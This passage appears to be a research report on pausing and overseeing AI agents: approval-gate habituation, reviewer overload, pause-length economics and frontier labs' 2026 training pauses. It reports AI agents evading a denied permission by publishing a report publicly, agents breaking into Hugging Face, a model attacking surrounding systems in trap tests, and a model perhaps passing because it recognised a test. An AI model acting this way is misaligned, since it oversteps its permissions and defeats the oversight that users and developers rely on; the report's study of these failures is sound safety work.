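When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice straight away picked the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent of the time for people with a forcing design. The share who found the right ingredient was 8 per cent with immediate advice, 27 per cent with forcing and 49 per cent with no AI, so forcing undid only part of the harm done by bad advice. On the full decision, which included choosing a substitute, forcing did not significantly reduce how often people followed the AI's mistakes. It also did not improve performance across all the questions, because the AI was usually right.

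The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the trial can't show whether a plain wait works as well as deciding first. The people who waited also had the photograph in front of them, so a reviewer who waits 30 seconds with nothing to examine would probably gain less.

Buçinca and her colleagues also reported that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this trade-off is weaker than for their main result. Although people found the forcing designs more complex, their average preference for them was not significantly lower. People who liked and trusted the system more did tend to do worse when it was wrong, which is a reason not to choose a review tool by asking reviewers which one they like.

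Those results came from one simple task, before today's AI agents existed, and newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In that study, three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, ran an experiment closer to overseeing agents. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

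According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively. It outperformed the what-if exercise but did not differ significantly from no exercise. After Ghosh and her colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's. The trial therefore gives little reason to expect that questions about a plan will make people better at checking it. Participants found the what-if exercise more helpful, although it performed worse.

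*Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) helps explain why the results vary. It sorts friction by whether it holds people back or spurs them on, and by whether it serves a goal they already have or opens up new possibilities. A waiting period before an impulsive purchase helps people do what they already meant to do, while a dialogue box that interrupts a routine click makes them notice something they had stopped looking at. Other kinds prompt people to act, as when Tesla's Autosteer makes drivers hold the wheel, or get them to value something besides speed. The model is conceptual and not based on a trial, but it suggests that designers commonly make the mistake of using a cooling-off period for the wrong problem. It suits reviewers who are tempted to act rashly, but most reviewers of automated systems work from habit without paying close attention,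 and a longer wait does little to change that.

La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, describe alternatives to waiting. An AI adviser can decline to answer when a case is too hard, present similar past cases, or argue one side while another adviser argues the other. The last approach could suit a pause, with one AI analyst looking for an innocent explanation of a pattern and another looking for a harmful one. But La Rosa and Beretta doubt that results from one person working with one AI carry over to whole organisations. They also warn that too much friction frustrates people, and that people get used to friction.

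The most useful hint may come from research on explanations. *AI Watchdog* also cites this research, which found across five studies with 731 people that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. If the same is true of pauses, designers should focus less on making them longer and more on making the evidence easy to check.

### Why approval gates wear out

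An approval gate is a pause that repeats, sometimes hundreds of times a day. People get used to it, as they do to any frequent and usually harmless signal, which psychologists call habituation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when rushed.

Developers' own figures fit this description. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of its requests for permission, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. A high approval rate proves little on its own, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous.

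Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, which replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

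One reason for caution is that the company used these numbers to justify replacing the requests with the checker. The testers were also working in a test environment and not on their own code, so they had little to lose. Each met only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. Still, 13.6 per cent is so low that even a large correction would leave most of the commands approved.

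The results also show that a tired person adds little to an automated check. People blocked only 6 commands that the checker let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands instead of 937, and would have interrupted everyone all day. But in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, the checker missed 17 per cent, often because it treated a vague instruction as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

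Many users turn off some or all of the requests. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run "setup.py" lets the agent run whatever the file contains.

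A second cause of decay is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Unlike habituation, it can affect a person's first decision as much as later ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI when correcting them took extra effort or when they thought well of AI.

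The size of automation bias depends on who is reviewing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people abandoned their first answer to follow incorrect AI advice. Members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent of cases and cadets at the US military academy at West Point in 3.9 per cent. Training or the academy's selection of students could explain the gap. More time may not reduce the bias much, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds the evidence inconclusive on whether time pressure worsens it.

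Reviewers also face sheer volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review). The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In the tenth month, output per person was nearly double the old level.

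Human review didn't keep up. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that engineers later reversed and the number of fixes both stayed flat. This may mean that the old reviews caught little, that the automated ones are good, or that the damage takes longer to show. Reversals are also a poor measure of patterns that emerge across many changes, because each change can work on its own while the code as a whole gets harder to understand.

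Giving reviewers AI tools doesn't clearly help them handle the volume of work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that those who used AI for review had less trouble with volume. Cause and effect may run the other way, since interviews suggested that people turn to AI review because they have too much to read.

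Reid and colleagues call the general problem oversight saturation, and note that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails. For example, a reviewer who needs a minute to judge each action can judge 60 an hour. Two hundred agents that each take one action a minute produce 12,000 an hour, so she can review one in 200. Requiring her approval for every action would either slow the agents down 200-fold or lead her to approve actions without judging them.

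The practical answer is to ask people about fewer, more important actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that blocks actions that are always too dangerous, approves those that carry little risk, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could reverse that harm. The filter blocks safe actions if its categories are too broad, but someone has to maintain a long list of rules if they are too narrow.

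Sandboxes also help by letting an agent act freely in a closed-off area where it can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent, but a sandbox only works if someone has set its boundaries correctly.

Another option is to approve whole plans. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some may have wanted a different plan, but they had read the one they rejected. Experienced users also seem to shift their attention rather than lose it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer single steps but interrupt more often during complex tasks.

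### Whether overseeing weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. As a result, people are least prepared for the rare cases where they are needed most.

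Mitchell and her colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will, without anyone intending it, reward smooth and confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without reading.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults. This is good evidence that AI help can impair learning, but it doesn't show that reviewing an agent's work erodes skills a person already has. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and her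 colleagues present it as a possibility, not a measured effect.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen. They could have added that adapting to a system that is nearly always right can mean learning not to check it.

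They propose many remedies, most of which cost little:

- Reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation.
- They review a finished unit of work as a batch instead of approving each step.
- They take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- The person who approves the work does not benefit from its approval.
- The organisation plants known errors and watches for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

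Batch review suits emergent patterns best, because it puts related actions side by side. The meal experiment gives some support to recording a view first. Most of the other techniques come from research on other kinds of work, and nobody seems to have tested the whole set on people who oversee AI agents. Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and her colleagues admit, and staff who know that a manager is timing their reviews can leave the window open while they do something else.

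### Two ways to end a pause

A pause can end by itself unless someone objects, or it can last until someone approves a restart. An email program's "undo" period and a blockchain timelock work the first way. Claude Code's checker uses the second as a fallback. If it blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, the agent stops and waits for a person, or the software shuts the agent down if it is running unattended.

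The choice matters most when nobody responds, because the reviewer is asleep, overloaded or unaware of the pause. Suppose the action is harmful with probability p, that letting it through would then cost H, and that blocking a harmless action costs D. If nobody has looked, resuming is the cheaper default only when

p < D / (D + H).

If a bad edit to a file with a saved earlier version costs £50 to fix, and blocking a good one costs £20 in lost work, resuming is better unless the chance of harm exceeds about 29 per cent. If wrongly deleting a database with no other copy costs £1 million, and a delay costs £200, the system should stay stopped unless the chance of harm is below 0.02 per cent. Nobody can estimate such a small probability with confidence, so in practice irreversible actions should wait for approval.

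| What the pause holds back | What should happen if nobody responds |
|---|---|
| An action that staff can easily reverse, such as an edit with a saved earlier version | The system resumes |
| Many actions, each easy to reverse | It resumes slowly, because reversing thousands of them may be hard |
| An action that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a file | It stays stopped |
| An action that is dangerous to delay, such as running a cooling pump | It goes to a safe state that designers chose beforehand |

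An action is reversible only if someone notices the harm in time. A wrong entry in a patient's record is easy to correct only until a doctor relies on it. Designers should therefore ask how long people would take to notice a mistake, as well as whether the software has an undo function. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action.

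When a system resumes by default, someone has to speak up to stop it, and each person may assume that another is checking. The one-day wait at Beanstalk failed because nobody objected. When a system stays stopped until someone approves it, one reviewer holds up everyone else's work, and if this happens often she will start approving by reflex. Requiring approval therefore works best for a small number of serious cases, which is another reason not to pause routine actions.

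*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies them permission. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A reviewer who refuses an action should say what result she wants to prevent, and the system should apply her refusal to other actions that would produce the same result.

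Bodkin and colleagues propose a much stricter form of the second ending for AI research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They must thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves, and the process that produced it. They don't have to explain what goes on inside the AI model beyond what the field understands. At least one person must understand each key aspect, but nobody has to know everything. If they fail, development of that work stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release.

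This requires reviewers to show that they understand the work, rather than just sign off on it, which anyone can do. That matters because Anthropic's definition of AI "leading" a piece of research, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it. So far, the audits are only a proposal. An auditor could pass someone who speaks fluently but understands little, and could miss patterns across many pieces of work by examining them one at a time. The prospect of an audit may itself help. In 1996 research cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

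### Restarting gradually

A paused system can restart in stages. Stock exchanges usually reopen a halted share with a batch auction. While trading is stopped, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, and the exchange publishes the price at which the orders would trade and any imbalance between buy and sell orders. It can extend the auction if that price falls outside its limits. After the auction, ordinary trading resumes with price bands still in force.

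Publishing these figures during the pause lets people see what would happen if trading resumed. If a large number of sell orders is waiting, people learn of it from the figures rather than from a crash in the first second of trading.

A team that oversees AI agents could restart them in much the same way. The agents would first submit their next actions without carrying them out. If 300 of 400 agents proposed to write to the same folder, reviewers would see the pattern before any of the writes happened and could extend the pause. Otherwise, the reviewers could release the reversible actions first, at a reduced rate, and the rest later. The agents would also have to recheck each waiting action before carrying it out.

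Nobody appears to have tried this with a large group of agents. The first batch of proposals shows only what the agents would do next, but a pattern may take hundreds of steps to form, so the reduced rate would have to last well beyond the first batch.

### Testing a pause

Drills test whether a pause works in practice, which a team can't tell from the design alone. Someone triggers the pause without warning, perhaps on a Saturday night, and an observer notes whether the named person answered the phone, whether the record was complete, and whether the reviewers answered the agreed question or started repairing things instead. In some drills, restarting should be the correct decision, or staff will learn that the expected answer is always to stay stopped.

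Planted cases test whether reviewers notice trouble. The research firm in Anthropic's study made this safe by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the command ran nothing dangerous. To test whether reviewers notice patterns that emerge across many actions, the team should plant a set of actions that look harmless individually, such as 40 agents each sending one small file to the same address, rather than a single outrageous command.

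A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. Planted cases also take up reviewers' time, and someone may dismiss a real attack as another test. Reviewers should treat every case as real until they have reported it, and only then learn whether it was planted.

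The team should also record how many pauses changed a decision, meaning that someone cancelled, altered or restricted what the system was about to do. For this count to be fair, the decision-maker has to write down, before the review starts, what she would do. Otherwise she may later believe that she had meant to cancel all along.

A low share can mean that little was wrong or that reviewers missed what was, and planted cases help to tell these apart. Suppose that 4 of 200 real pauses led reviewers to cancel something harmful. If they catch 90 per cent of planted cases, the pauses probably contained four or five real problems. If they catch 15 per cent, the better estimate is

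4 / 0.15 ≈ 27,

which means that about 23 problems went through. The estimate assumes that planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones. They are probably easier, because their designer knew what to hide, so the true number of missed problems may be higher still.

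## What slower response costs, and how long a pause should last

A pause that holds back harmful changes can also hold back repairs. If a company makes every software change wait two days for review, reviewers have time to find a fault before the change goes live. But if they miss it, the fix also has to wait two days, which prolongs the damage.

### Delaying an action and delaying its correction

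A late correction can also make things worse, because whoever makes it is responding to a situation that has since changed. This is what happened to the two energy suppliers whose customers' decisions took effect two rounds late. The simplest equation for it is

x′(t) = −k·x(t − δ).

Here x is the error (how far the system is from where it should be), k is how strongly someone corrects it, and δ is the age of the information they act on. The error shrinks smoothly to zero if there is no delay, but otherwise the outcome depends on k times δ.

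In a simple example, a shower tap is set 10 degrees too cold. Each second, the person in the shower adjusts the setting by a fifth of the error she feels (k = 0.2), but the water takes δ seconds to reach her.

| Delay δ | kδ | What happens to the tap setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.2 | It settles without overshooting |
| 5 seconds | 1.0 | It goes 5 degrees too hot, then about 2 too cold, and settles |
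| 10 seconds | 2.0 | It goes 15 degrees too hot, then about 21 too cold, and the swings keep growing |

With the ten-second delay, the water first feels right after 15 seconds, but by then she has set the tap 15 degrees too hot.

The swings grow once kδ exceeds π/2, about 1.57. A swing of constant size, x = cos(ωt), satisfies the equation only if ω = k and ωδ = π/2, so every correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. If kδ is below 1/e, about 0.37, there is no overshoot.

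A team can make the same mistake with AI agents. It reads hour-old figures on what the agents are spending, cuts their limits again every few minutes because the figures haven't changed, and finds an hour later that it has stopped most of the work. The team could correct more gently, by no more than about 37 per cent of the error per hour, but that is a poor choice if harm is spreading. Getting fresher figures is usually better.

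### What to exempt, and how people abuse exemptions

Warnings should therefore reach people immediately, and people should be able to stop the system, cancel an action or make repairs without waiting out the delay. Compound's delay also applied to repairs, so it had to wait a week to correct its own faulty update.

Most software relies on packages that other people publish. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can release a malicious version, and automated tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. A "dependency cooldown" makes those tools ignore a new version until it has been public for some days. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten such attacks and that the window for attack was less than a week in eight of them, which is the argument for waiting seven days.

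The blogger insanitybit (2025) objects in *on dependency cooldowns* that users also wait longer for bug fixes and for security patches, which they often need without delay. Woodruff answers, in a Hacker News thread under a comment by compumike, that Dependabot, a widely used update tool, skips the cooldown when a security advisory has been published. On this view, a known flaw is more urgent than the general risk that an update is malicious.

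Other tools let users exempt packages they trust. Willison (2026) lists two, pnpm and Yarn. This is riskier, because the attack works by taking over an account that people already trust. As Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* points out, a cooldown can't tell a trusted maintainer's urgent fix from an attacker's release. (Sonatype sells a product that screens packages, so it has a reason to stress this.)

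An emergency exemption from the wait is safer if someone other than the person who benefits from it has to confirm the emergency, and if it covers only stopping, cancelling and reverting to a version that has already been through the wait. Even reverting can reopen an old security hole. An attacker or a hurried colleague can hide something in new code, so an urgent new fix should get a quick check by a second person and a full review afterwards.

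People who gain from a stoppage can also abuse a pause mechanism by raising false alarms. A broad exemption can move the activity somewhere worse. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a pause on AI development with an exception for national security could push the work into the military, with less openness and democratic oversight. A simple safeguard is to count how often people use the exemption. If a third of all changes skip the delay as "urgent", the delay has largely stopped working.

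### A rule for the length of a pause

For everything that isn't exempt, a designer can estimate how long to wait. Let p be the chance of a serious fault, L the loss it would cause, and b the benefit forgone each day. The chance that a pause of T days reveals the fault in time is taken to be

1 − e^(−T/τ),

where τ is the average time reviewers need to find a fault. They find about 63 per cent of faults within τ days and 95 per cent within three times that. The net value of the pause is then

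pL(1 − e^(−T/τ)) − bT.

One more day is worth having as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than b. The gain from an extra day shrinks as the pause goes on, and it equals b when

T = τ·ln(pL/(bτ)).

Suppose a new system has a 10 per cent chance of a fault that would cost £2 million, so pL is £200,000. Each day of waiting costs £5,000, and τ is ten days. The best pause is 10 × ln 4, or about 14 days.

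| Pause | Chance of finding the fault | Expected loss avoided | Benefit forgone | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | £101,000 | £35,000 | £66,000 |
| 14 days | 75% | £151,000 | £70,000 | £81,000 |
| 21 days | 88% | £176,000 | £105,000 | £71,000 |
| 40 days | 98% | £196,000 | £200,000 | −£4,000 |

Making the pause a week too long or too short costs only £10,000 to £15,000, so a rough estimate of the best length is enough. If pL is less than bτ, even the first day of delay costs more than it saves, so no pause is worthwhile.

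The formula omits the cost of fixing a fault that is found in time. It also gives every day of waiting the same cost, although the last day of a delay may cost far more if it misses a legal deadline.

Past faults give an estimate of τ. If a week is enough to expose eight out of ten malicious packages, τ is about 4.3 days, and a seven-day wait is best for a team whose expected loss from a bad update equals about 22 days of the update's benefits. Ten attacks are a small sample, though, and the true share could plausibly be from 44 to 97 per cent. The estimate also depends on somebody checking new packages while others wait. If security firms scan them, τ stays the same even when everyone else waits, but if people discover attacks mainly by falling victim to them, a cooldown that everyone adopts will make τ longer.

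### Why a pause that teaches little is worth little

Slower reviewers need a longer pause up to a point, but in the same example, a pause stops being worth it once reviewers are slow enough.

| Average time to find a fault (τ) | Best pause | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.7 days | £177,000 |
| 5 days | 10.4 days | £123,000 |
| 10 days | 13.9 days | £81,000 |
| 20 days | 13.9 days | £31,000 |
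| 30 days | 8.6 days | £7,000 |
| 40 days | none | £0 |

The best length is the same for τ = 10 and τ = 20, but the pause is worth less than half as much when reviewers learn half as fast. Spending money on better logs or more reviewers is therefore often better than extending the pause. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a model of when to launch superintelligent AI. The model favours an earlier launch when safety progress is very fast, because a long wait is unnecessary, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

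A pause can even do harm if the existing system keeps running in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this for advanced AI. While a developer stops building stronger models, its current one still carries some danger, w, each month. If safety research reduces later danger by a fraction m for each month of the pause, and A is the total danger still ahead, a short pause saves

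m·A − w

per month. If m is zero, nobody learns anything and the pause only adds exposure. Timing matters too. In Gan's main scenario, where development at full speed takes 18 months, an extra month at the usual rate of safety research stops paying after about 16 months. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce. The scenario's numbers come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the trade-off and don't measure it.

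### When nobody knows the chance of a fault

For a new kind of system, p may be little more than a guess, but errors in p matter fairly little because the formula uses its logarithm. Doubling p lengthens the best pause by τ·ln 2, or about seven days in the example, and halving p shortens it by the same amount. If the team waits 14 days and the true chance is 5 or 20 per cent instead of 10, the result is only £10,000 to £15,000 worse than with the best pause. If the true chance is below 2.5 per cent, however, it is better not to pause at all.

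If the team has to fix the length of the pause in advance, only its average estimate of p matters. Suppose it thinks p is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent. The average is 10 per cent, so it should still wait 14 days. If a quick test could show which figure was right, the team would skip the pause at 1 per cent and wait 20 days at 19 per cent. Its average net value would rise from about £81,000 to £114,000, so the test is worth up to about £33,000.

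Often the team can keep deciding as it goes. Each quiet day makes a fault less likely, provided that people are really looking. The pause should end when the chance that a fault remains falls below

bτ/L,

which is 2.5 per cent here. Starting from 10 per cent, that takes nearly 15 quiet days. (It is slightly longer than the fixed pause because a team that finds the fault early can stop waiting.) If reviewers see something odd on day ten, their estimate rises and the pause continues. Bostrom also finds that a policy which responds to safety tests does better than a fixed date, launching early after repeated passes and later after failures, as long as decision-makers really let the results change what they do.

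Not knowing how fast people learn is a bigger problem. Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Unless safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as his scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. If it is 69 per cent as productive, one policy that works is to put all the developer's computing power into safety research for a year, and to keep most of it there once development resumes. This leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 75 per cent in the main full-speed scenario, but customers get no service for the first two and a half years. A team planning an ordinary pause faces a smaller version of this problem. It can promise a date or a level of safety, but to promise both it has to know how quickly its reviewers find faults. Planted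 cases can help it estimate that.

### Keeping options open

Waiting is more valuable before an irreversible step. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. Development destroys the option of preserving the area later, so they argued that even a planner who doesn't mind risk should count that loss against development.

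Suppose an action has a 70 per cent chance of gaining £100 and a 30 per cent chance of losing £100. Acting now is worth £40 on average. If waiting costs £10 and reveals the outcome in advance, the owner acts only if she will gain, so waiting is worth 0.7 × £100 − £10 = £60. If waiting reveals nothing, it is worth only £30, so she should act now. She should also act now if she can reverse a bad outcome for £10, because acting is then worth 0.7 × £100 − 0.3 × £10 = £67. A pause therefore has option value only if people learn something during it and couldn't cheaply undo the action later.

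Economists have applied this reasoning to AI and reached different conclusions about how fast society should adopt it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so adoption should start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and speed up later.

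In an example by Acemoglu and Lensman, full adoption takes about 40 years if there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful and half the sectors cannot switch back. It takes almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The final version of their paper (2024) specifies that this holds if the damage is large. Private firms adopt too quickly because they ignore part of the damage to others.

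Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives with time, regardless of how much people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that a regulator discovers harm only through use, and that more use makes discovery more likely. He compares this with learning in a laboratory, and his results depend on whether the regulator initially expects more benefit than harm.

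| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic; in some cases faster if pessimistic |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

For example, let the technology bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, or do harm of 2 if it is dangerous, and let the later period count for 90 per cent as much. Without learning, adoption pays only if the chance of danger is below 50 per cent. If full use in the first period reveals the danger and people can then stop, it pays up to about 66 per cent. (Gans's manuscript gives a higher limit, apparently because of a sign error.)

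In both models, an optimistic regulator should slow down when adoption is irreversible. The models differ mainly on whether regulators learn anything just by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may add to learning as well as to risk. For emergent patterns, Gans's assumption is probably closer to the truth. He points out that a new social media algorithm may look harmless in the short term and still change behaviour once it is widely used. Similarly, a group of AI agents switched off for a month won't show how its members interact, so they have to run during the pause, somewhere their actions can be reversed.

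In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. Their regulator doesn't know how a firm learns or exactly what it wants, only that it cares less about harm, or more about success, than society does. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology may have grown by each date and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a tax on risky research and a fixed quota on experiments. The moving cap resembles a staged release, but the proof assumes that the regulator can work out the best path from what she knows, which is the difficult part in practice.

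### The case for acting fast and correcting fast

Many people think this gives too much weight to waiting, partly because b can be very large. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might cure. If it extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, people alive today would gain expected years of life from launching it at once, even if the chance that it killed everyone were 97 per cent. This calculation counts only people who already exist, and Bostrom wrote in an online discussion that he would not argue that doing so is the correct view. But the basic point also applies to ordinary systems. If a hospital delays a tool that spots sepsis early, some patients may die who would have lived, and nobody will know which ones.

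The benefits of acting quickly can also rise suddenly in an emergency. In the example above, no pause is worthwhile once a day's delay costs more than £20,000, only four times the normal figure. A review period that makes sense in an ordinary week can be a serious mistake during a flood or a cyberattack, so the rule should specify who may shorten it and on what evidence.

Delay can also hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers don't have to wait. Once a security patch is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. If they break into 1 per cent of unpatched companies a day, a seven-day wait gives each company about a 7 per cent chance of a break-in. Exempting patches covered by security advisories from the wait helps, but only with flaws that someone has recognised and reported. Rivals who don't pause gain a similar advantage.

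In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, argues more broadly against human review before each decision. He compares it to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. He accepts that AI can repeat one error on a huge scale, but would control this with tests before release, live monitoring, circuit breakers and checks by a different AI model. He would keep prior human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect individuals. The Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities whose resolution he quotes, takes nearly the opposite view, doubting that oversight means much if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them.

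Palmer offers no data, but arithmetic supports him for routine decisions. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all takes about 167 hours a day and costs roughly £3,300 at £20 an hour. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the checks prevent at most ten errors a day, so they are worthwhile only if each error would cost over £330 more to fix afterwards. If reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, that threshold rises to about £2,450.

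Fast correction works only if people act on warnings, and they let the run continue after OpenAI's alert of 27 June. It also can't recover lost money or leaked data.

The choice depends largely on how much harm a fault does before people stop it. Suppose again that there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault. If it would do £20,000 of damage a day and monitoring would take two days to catch it, the expected loss is £4,000, far less than the £70,000 cost of a 14-day pause. If the same fault could do £2 million of damage before anyone reacted, the expected loss would be £200,000, and the pause would be worth its cost.

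## Waiting periods and training pauses in frontier AI development

The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier developers, now have to decide when to pause their own work. They train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and software adjusts it to favour whatever scored well. A company can pause either stage, or temporarily withhold a finished model from some kinds of work. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic tried all three in 2026.

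Three years earlier, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, had published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer is known to have paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly rejected the letter, saying it missed technical nuances, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026).

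In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still thinks the letter came too early. He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently by themselves or deceive anyone much, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point under the formula for the length of a pause, because a pause is worth little when people learn slowly. But his argument applies mainly to research on how models misbehave. Developers could have used six months in 2023 to build secure test environments and monitoring, which OpenAI was still extending in August 2026.

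### OpenAI's pauses of August and September

Right after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon allowed a more limited way to run code, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. It also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

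The break-in was one trigger, and the other was early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had slowed one of its models for that reason before. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February.

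Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pause. Safety research had priority in moving to the new, more secure environments. OpenAI restarted its largest planned RL run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

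OpenAI used the pause to separate risky work from the internet and from its other systems, to remove shared services that agents might exploit, and to attack its own defences. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This extra computing is still needed after the pause, so part of the slowdown is permanent.

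In tests led by experts, the company also learned that Astra could find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. It then set a trap based on the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra did not try in any. These are OpenAI's own results, and Astra might have behaved well because it recognised the trap as a test.

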